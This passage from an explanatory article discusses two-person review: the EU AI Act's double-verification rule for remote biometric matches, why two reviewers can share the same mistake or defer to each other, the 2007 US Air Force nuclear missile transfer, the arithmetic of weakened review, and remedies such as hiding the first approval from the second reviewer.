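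The EU's AI Act requires two people for a different purpose, to catch a machine's mistakes. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027.

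The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm. According to the Act's introductory text, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and an automatic record of the two verifications may be enough. Such a record can show that two people pressed a button even if one of them never compared the faces.

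Two careful reviewers may make the same mistake when checking a face recognition match. The software searches millions of faces and returns the ones most like the person in the picture, so a false match will often be a close lookalike. Reviewers therefore see the cases that both are most likely to get wrong. Checking other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in another city that day, could be more useful than a second look at the photographs.

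### How a second approval fails

A second approval also loses its value when either reviewer relies on the other to check the change carefully. The second reviewer may defer to a respected colleague. The first may read quickly because someone else will check the change later, and both may still believe it is getting a careful review.

The US Air Force had a similar failure in August 2007, when airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads, and the plane flew them to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several groups should have checked the missiles along the way but skipped or shortened their inspections. One of the bomber's crew looked only at the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the ones without nuclear warheads.

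Simple arithmetic shows how much protection this can remove. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each missed 30% of faults both missed only 9%. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's verdict without reading half of the time, the share of faults that both miss is

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195

or 19.5%. If the first reviewer also relaxes, and so misses 50% of faults instead of 30%, the share rises to 32.5%. That is worse than having one careful reviewer who knows that nobody else will look.

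The obvious remedy is to hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded one. But the reviewers then can't learn from each other's comments while they review, and they may waste time reporting the same fault. A company could do this only for its most dangerous changes, and let the two reviewers discuss them once both have decided.

The company could also measure how much its reviewers defer to each other. For a few months, software would hide the first approval on a random half of the changes that need two approvals, and the company would compare how often second reviewers raised a real problem in each half. If they found more problems when they couldn't see the first approval, some of them had been approving changes with little checking of their own.
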